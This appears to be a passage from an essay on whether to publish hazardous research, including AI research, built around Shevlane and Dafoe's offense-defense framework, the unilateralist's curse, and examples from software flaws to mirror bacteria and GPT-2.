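Shevlane and Dafoe offer a framework for deciding whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. How much it helps attackers depends on whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another, and whether they could understand and use it. The same factors apply to defenders, along with three others: how many more people would work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it would be to spread.

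Software flaws often do well on these measures because attackers may find them independently, and makers can usually write a patch within weeks and distribute it automatically. By contrast, when a researcher revealed a weakness in master-key systems in 2003, the only complete remedy was to replace the locks in each building. Publishing uranium enrichment research in the 1960s would have been worse, since a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

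Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Misuse of AI often exploits social habits, which are hard to change. They cite criminals who used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, which worked because people reasonably rely on voices to recognise one another. The argument is less convincing for AI research that finds ordinary software flaws, because developers can patch those whether a person or a machine found them.

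The framework can give different answers for a finding's details and its direction. A direction helps skilled outsiders most, as in the earlier table, and Shevlane and Dafoe call these outsiders' range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Some defenders, like the health ministries in the H5N1 case, may also need only the direction.

The main argument for openness is that nobody knows in advance who will have the knowledge a defence needs. Synthetic biologists who planned mirror bacteria needed immunologists to explain the danger, and a private group might never have included any. Openness also allows others to expose false alarms, as other laboratories did with the botulinum toxin. It lets outsiders see what AI companies are working on, which Shevlane and Dafoe consider necessary for holding the companies to account. Lewis and colleagues add that secrecy makes accidents more likely, because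 well-meaning people don't know what to avoid.

These arguments are very strong for mirror life, where well-meaning scientists were most likely to create the danger. They are weaker for a finding that nobody would come across by accident and for which no defence exists. Researchers can also disclose that a risk exists while keeping secret how to cause it, so the benefits of openness don't justify publishing every detail.

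### How one publisher can undo everyone else's restraint

Withholding a finding fails if even one person who has it decides to publish. The Brown University students who rebuilt GPT-2 released their version to show that withholding the original was futile. Esvelt warns that a single well-meaning scientist can release a hazard that nobody can take back.

Suppose ten teams independently make the same dangerous discovery, and each has a 90 per cent chance of correctly deciding to keep it private. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. If the teams voted, the chance that half or more would favour publication would be only about 1 in 600. But teams often don't know about one another, and asking around could reveal the discovery.

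Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that authors deciding whether to publish ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They reject the argument, which authors sometimes make, that they may as well publish because somebody else soon will. Their rule is a good one, because a field in which everyone relied on that argument could never hold anything back. It is hard to follow, though, because an author who holds back may lose the credit to a less careful rival.

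An author who decides to wait could help protect their claim to having the result first by publishing a hash of the finished paper, without a title or subject, on the day they complete it. The hash reveals nothing about the contents, but when the author releases the paper, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the author had the result on that date.
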